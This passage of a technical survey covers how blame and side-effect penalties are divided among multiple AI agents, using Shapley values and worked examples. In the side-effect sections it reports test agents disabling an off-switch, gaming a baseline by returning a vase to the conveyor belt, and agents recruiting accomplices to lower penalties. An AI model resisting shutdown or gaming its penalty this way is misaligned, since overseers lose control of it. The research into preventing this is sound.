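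The method divides this effect as follows:

1. It simulates the case with the other treatment and records how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards.
2. It returns to the original treatment at step 10 but gives both agents those different later actions. The improvement is the part of the effect that passes through the agents, here 0.374.
3. The remaining 0.446 is the part that passes through the patient's condition.
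4. It divides the agents' part by Shapley value. A coalition's worth is the improvement when only its members act differently and the others repeat what they actually did.

Triantafyllou and colleagues do not list the separate coalition worths for this case, but we can choose figures that reproduce their shares. Suppose changing only the AI's later actions would add 0.10 to the chance of success, and changing only the clinician's would add 0.04. The AI's share is then (0.10 + 0.374 − 0.04)/2 = 0.217, and the clinician's is 0.157.

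| Route from the treatment to the outcome | Effect | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| AI's later actions | 0.217 | 26.5% |
| Clinician's later actions | 0.157 | 19.1% |

This makes the earlier point about knowledge more precise. A clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI may not be able to predict its reactions. If we excuse the clinician for that part of the effect, 73.5 per cent of the blame for the treatment remains.

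The main experiment used 600 failed cases and 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The separate effects of the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95 per cent, while the Shapley shares always added up. The clinician's share fell as the clinician trusted the AI more and overrode it less often, reaching zero with complete trust.

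The method does not count the influence of agents that only send messages. In another experiment, a language model instructed two robots that collected objects. When the researchers made one robot pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but the method gave the model a share of zero. This is because the method sets the robots' later actions directly, so the instructions cannot influence them. The method would therefore assign no responsibility to a planner whose bad instructions caused an accident.

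The results also depend on assumptions that data cannot fully test. Records may show how often patients recover under each treatment, but not whether a particular patient would have recovered under the other treatment. Triantafyllou and colleagues must make an assumption about how chance affects each step in order to get a single answer.

### Responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

Mu and Najib model agents who choose actions at the same time, with chance determining what happens next. Each agent's strategy gives the probability of every action in each situation. They count an agent as responsible for a harm if it belongs to some coalition whose strategies guarantee the harm, but would not guarantee it if the agent were removed. They define v(S) as the lowest probability of harm that the other agents could achieve while the members of S keep their actual strategies. An agent's degree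 of responsibility is its Shapley value in the game v.

In one example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Braking would have failed to stop vehicle 1 with probability 0.2 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6.

| Vehicles that keep their actual strategy | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Vehicle 1 | 0.60 |
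| Vehicle 2 | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Vehicle 1's responsibility is ((0.60 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.20))/2 = 0.64, and vehicle 2's is 0.24. They add up to 0.88, the avoidable part of the risk.

The avoidable-loss method also gives shares of 0.64 and 0.24, because vehicle 1 could have reduced the risk by 0.8 alone, vehicle 2 by 0.4 alone, and both together by 0.88. This method calculates the effect of coalition members correcting their behaviour, while the other method assumes that everyone outside the coalition does so. Reversing each joining order turns one calculation into the other, so the two methods always give the same shares if they measure the same harm over the same policies.

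Vehicle 1 is more responsible because it had better brakes, a result Mu and Najib find intuitive. But if its brakes had been as bad as vehicle 2's, its responsibility would have fallen to 0.32 and vehicle 2's would have risen to the same value. An owner could therefore reduce a vehicle's responsibility by neglecting its brakes. To avoid this, the analyst would have to include maintenance among the owner's choices, or compare each vehicle with the standard its owner had a duty to meet.

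Mu and Najib also subtract each agent's responsibility from its reward and calculate an equilibrium in which the vehicles brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625. This result is unreliable because the calculation uses coalition worths that conflict with those above. The conflicting worths make vehicle 1's responsibility zero whatever it does, even if neither vehicle brakes.

The paper contains no experiments, but it proves that computing the degrees takes only polynomial memory. The computation can still be slow, because the algorithm goes through every coalition.

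### Could these methods handle hundreds of agents?

None of the four papers tests its method on more than four agents, so for larger groups we can judge the methods only by how much computation they need. Three hundred agents can form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ coalitions. Under the earlier sampling bound, 1,879 joining orders are enough to estimate every agent's share of a probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, which means calculating up to 563,700 coalition worths.

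Sampling is not enough for the Shapley versions of avoidable loss and of Mu and Najib's degree, because computing each coalition's worth requires finding the best joint policy for a group. With two actions each, 300 agents have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ joint actions in every situation. The rule that blames each agent for what it could have avoided alone needs only 300 single-agent optimisations, but it assigns no blame when several agents made the same mistake and correcting one of them would not have helped.

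The search for actual causes is exhaustive, and Triantafyllou and colleagues say that harder problems will need a more scalable algorithm. In their tests, they changed at most four actions at a time. Even with that limit, if 300 agents acted once each, there would be about 331 million sets of four actions to check.

The decomposition of a single action's effect is the best candidate. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest a sampling method whose number of evaluations grows roughly as n(log n)². For 300 agents, this is about 9,800 evaluations, ignoring a constant factor, or nearly a million runs with the 100 simulations per effect that they used. Most of these runs don't need the agents, because once the method has recorded how the agents would have acted in each of the 100 simulations, it can value every coalition by replaying those actions in the environment. In the robot experiment, the language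 model accounted for more than 90 per cent of the time needed to simulate a case, so replaying actions would save most of the computing time.

Such replays require an accurate simulator of the environment, which may not exist for agents that act on the open internet. Sampling is also too imprecise to measure small shares, and the average share among 300 agents is only 0.3 per cent of the effect, so the estimates could identify a few agents with large shares but not rank the rest. An investigator could first divide the agents into, say, ten groups by owner or role, which requires calculating only 1,024 coalition worths, and then examine the groups with the largest shares.

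## Side-effect penalties when several agents act

Assigning blame after the event does not undo the harm, so some AI safety researchers instead build a charge for harm into the agent's reward. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not need. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Nobody can list every vase in advance, so they subtract a general penalty for disruption:

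reward = task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state).

Here d measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and β is a weight. β should be high enough that the agent won't break the vase to take a slightly shorter path, but low enough that it will break the eggs to make the omelette.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the penalty is the agent's counterfactual contribution to disruption instead of value. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early version that compares the world where the AI is switched on with the world where it never was switched on. One of their measures tracks millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, so that a powerful AI could not take control without disturbing some of them.

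### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure disruption by the options that an action closes off. The reachability R(x; y) says how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. If there are M possible states, the relative reachability penalty for being in state x instead of the baseline b is

d(x; b) = (1/M) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0),

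where the sum runs over all states y. Suppose a room contains two vases and the agent can otherwise move freely. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, so d is 0.5. Breaking both leaves only a quarter of the states reachable, so d is 0.75.

In one 2018 experiment, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry human while an agent walked to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because a state with uneaten sushi would otherwise have become unreachable. The agent left the sushi alone when the baseline was inaction, since the human would have eaten it anyway.

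Using inaction as the baseline caused a different problem in a test that rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from the belt. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it broke as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only.

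### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them. If Qⱼ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could expect under auxiliary function j after taking action a in state s, the penalty is

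P(s, a) = Σ |Qⱼ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, no action)|,

and the agent's reward becomes

task reward − λ × P(s, a)/Σ Qⱼ(s, no action).

Dividing by the last sum keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different situations. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

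In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, with tasks such as reaching a goal without pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. Although the auxiliary functions were random, the full method got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed in two, disabling the off-switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt in the other. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both if it used their baseline and also penalised gains, so the results are stronger evidence for those two choices than for measuring impact by goals rather than states.

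### Later work

The exact version of relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside small grid worlds. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) still found serious problems in defining low impact, let alone implementing it.

Researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents instead of training against them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). For example, *HarvestBench* (2026) tests how much fuel an agent will use to avoid killing animals when its task never mentions that harm.

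*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies an explicit penalty to agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the rate of granting favours from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents asking for them fell by the same 7 percentage points. Automatic feedback about downstream errors looked more promising, since agents could keep granting favours in safer ways.

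A harmful favour involves two agents, one who asks for it and one who agrees to do it. The side-effect penalties from 2018 and 2019, however, were designed for a single learning agent and treat everyone else as part of the environment.

### A harm that either agent could cause

Suppose agents A and B can each take a shortcut that ruins a shared database. Each gains 3 by taking it, and the harm is 10 whether one or both do. If both do, the total is 3 + 3 − 10 = −4.

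Each agent's counterfactual penalty is then 0, because the other would have ruined the database anyway. Each keeps its gain of 3 and would get 0 if it refrained, so both taking the shortcut is an equilibrium. Both refraining is also an equilibrium, because an agent that took the shortcut alone would be penalized 10, but nothing moves the agents from the bad equilibrium to the good one.

A Shapley split gives each agent a penalty of 5 when both take the shortcut. Each would end up with −2, so both stop taking it and the total is 0.

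Penalizing each agent for the whole harm would not solve the problem. If B has ruined the database, A receives a penalty of 10 whatever it does, so it still gains 3 by taking the shortcut. Penalties with a starting-state baseline work this way, and they also give A a reason to interfere with B.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar failure with only one agent. The agent is driving a car on a winding road, and the car would crash if the agent did nothing. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

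Relative reachability can penalize agents too little even when they cause separate damage. If A breaks one of the two vases and B breaks the other, the joint penalty is 0.75, but each agent's counterfactual penalty is only 0.25. With ten agents and ten vases, the joint penalty is 0.999 and each agent's counterfactual penalty is 1/1,024, because each broken vase halves the number of states still reachable. A Shapley split would assign each agent a penalty of about 0.1.

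### A harm that needs both agents

Now suppose the database has a backup. A's shortcut ruins the database and B's ruins the backup, so the harm of 10 occurs only if both take their shortcuts. Each agent gains 6 by taking its own shortcut.

| Case | Who acts | Total | Counterfactual penalty for each that acts | Shapley penalty for each that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices, gain 3 | One | −7 | 10 | 10 |
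| Either suffices, gain 3 | Both | −4 | 0 | 5 |
| Both needed, gain 6 | One | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both needed, gain 6 | Both | 2 | 10 | 5 |

With the counterfactual penalty, one agent takes its shortcut and the other refrains, because joining in would bring a penalty of 10 for a gain of 6. The total is 6, the best possible. With the Shapley penalty, the second agent's penalty is only 5 and joining in leaves it 1 better off, so both act and the total falls to 2. The Shapley penalty is therefore too weak here, and the counterfactual penalty is too weak in the case where the Shapley penalty works.

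If the harm is H and each agent gains g by acting, the counterfactual penalty allows a harmful equilibrium in the first case whenever g is below H/2. The Shapley penalty fails in the second case when g is between H/2 and H. This range widens as more agents become necessary for the harm. If ten agents are all needed for a harm of 10 and each gains 2, the Shapley penalty is 1 each, so all ten act. Their gains minus the harm come to 10, but would come to 18 if one agent refrained.

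An owner who controls all the agents could give each one the larger of the two penalties. This gives the right result in both two-agent cases, but it can still deter worthwhile actions when the agents' gains differ. Suppose either agent is enough to cause a harm of 10, and A gains 7 and B gains 4. If both act, the total gain minus the harm is 1, but B's penalty would be 5, so B doesn't act. A's penalty would then be 10, so A doesn't act either.

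Armstrong and Levinstein exploit the difference between agents' separate and joint effects. In their example, one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate for a laser that will deflect an asteroid, and another calculates the vertical one. Each assumes that the other is switched off, in which case the laser would miss and the AI's answer would change little. Since both are in fact on, their answers together allow the laser to deflect the asteroid.

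They also warn that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. This may stop an AI from using the others in its plans, but it does not prevent harm that takes both agents to cause. An agent that assumes the other is switched off expects to cause no harm, so in the backup example both would take their shortcuts.

### The general form

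A Shapley-split penalty would give agent i the reward

task reward of i − λ × φᵢ(h),

where h(S) is the side effect when only the agents in S act and the others follow their baseline policies. It can be calculated as d(state if S acts; state if nobody acts), so h is 0 for the empty coalition. The penalties then add up to λ times the total side effect.

The designer would need:

- A single measure of the agents' joint effect on the environment, and a weight λ that converts it into units of reward.
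- A baseline policy for every agent that does not itself cause harm, unlike letting go of the wheel on a winding road.
- A model that predicts the effect of each coalition, or of enough sampled coalitions to estimate the shares.
- A rule for delayed effects, since A may ruin the database months before B ruins the backup.
- A fixed list of agents, so that owners can't lower their charges by merging them.

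Even with all of these, the Shapley penalty can encourage agents to recruit accomplices. When either agent alone is enough to cause the harm of 10, A's penalty is 10 if it acts alone but 5 if it persuades B to join in. The counterfactual penalty encourages recruiting more strongly, because A's penalty falls to 0 when B joins in.

For very large groups, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to populations in which each agent is negligible. This value adds up an agent's marginal effect as everyone's activity rises together from the baseline to its actual level. The method avoids listing coalitions, but it works better for effects that grow smoothly than for abrupt ones, such as a database going from intact to ruined.

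### How published methods divide a joint penalty

No published method appears to train agents on Shapley shares of a departure from a baseline, so the Shapley-split penalty is an untested illustration. Mu and Najib come closest. Their vehicles weigh travel time against a Shapley share of responsibility for a crash, but the penalty covers one specified harm, and Mu and Najib did not train any agents. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses Shapley values to rank agents after a safety violation.

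The training method in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* would include such a penalty if the designer subtracted λ times the side effect from the system's score. Because Shapley values are additive, each agent's share would then be its share of the task score minus λ times its share of the side effect.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide a joint penalty in another way. Their main example is a group of warehouse robots that block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. If p is the current penalty, m the largest possible one and qᵢ the lowest that robot i could have achieved by changing only its own load, robot i pays in proportion to

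(m + p − qᵢ)/2,

apart from a tiny constant. The payments add up to p. With m = 10, both database examples give charges of 5 each, the same as the Shapley split.

The two methods differ when a bystander is present. Suppose two robots block the corridor together, for a penalty of 10, while a third works elsewhere. The formula assigns them 4, 4 and 2, while the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 0. If the largest possible penalty were 100, the formula would assign 3.44, 3.44 and 3.13, so the bystander's share would be almost as large as the others'.

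Rustagi and Saisubramanian rule out the Shapley value because they consider it too slow for hundreds of agents. The exact calculation is too slow in general, but not for the penalty in their experiments, which depends only on how many robots have a feature, such as carrying a large shelf. If an absent robot counts as carrying nothing, the robots with a given feature are interchangeable, and each one's Shapley value is an equal share of the penalty for that feature.

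In a test with two real robots, their method reduced the share of states with side effects from 40.33 to 10.33 per cent. A modified difference reward reduced it only to 38.86 per cent. But that reward, as printed, subtracts the highest penalty a robot could have caused instead of the lowest, so the test does not show how counterfactual penalties would have performed. The robots also put their tasks first and use the penalties only to choose among equally good ways of completing them, so they would not give up even a small gain on a task to prevent a large harm.

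*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides a shared safety penalty among agents according to how strongly a small change in each agent's action would affect the violation. In its example, three robots carry a load towards an obstacle. Equal penalties leave them deadlocked, although only one needs to change direction. In transport tasks, the method's rate of safe successes was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained methods. But it measures only the size of an agent's influence, so a robot steering the load away from the obstacle can be penalised as much as one pushing towards it. The method also adjusts the weight on the penalty during training, raising it when the average violation exceeds a set limit, which would be one way to choose λ.

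*CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, instead penalizes each vehicle for the risk that a safer action would have avoided. If neither of two vehicles could have reduced the risk alone, it assigns both a responsibility of 0, as the counterfactual penalty does for the database. *LOPT* (2023) trains a central planner to set a tax or allowance for each agent according to its effect on everyone's welfare. The planner isn't tied to either formula, so it could learn to tax each agent 5 when either one alone is enough to cause the harm and 10 when both are needed, if its training included both kinds of case.
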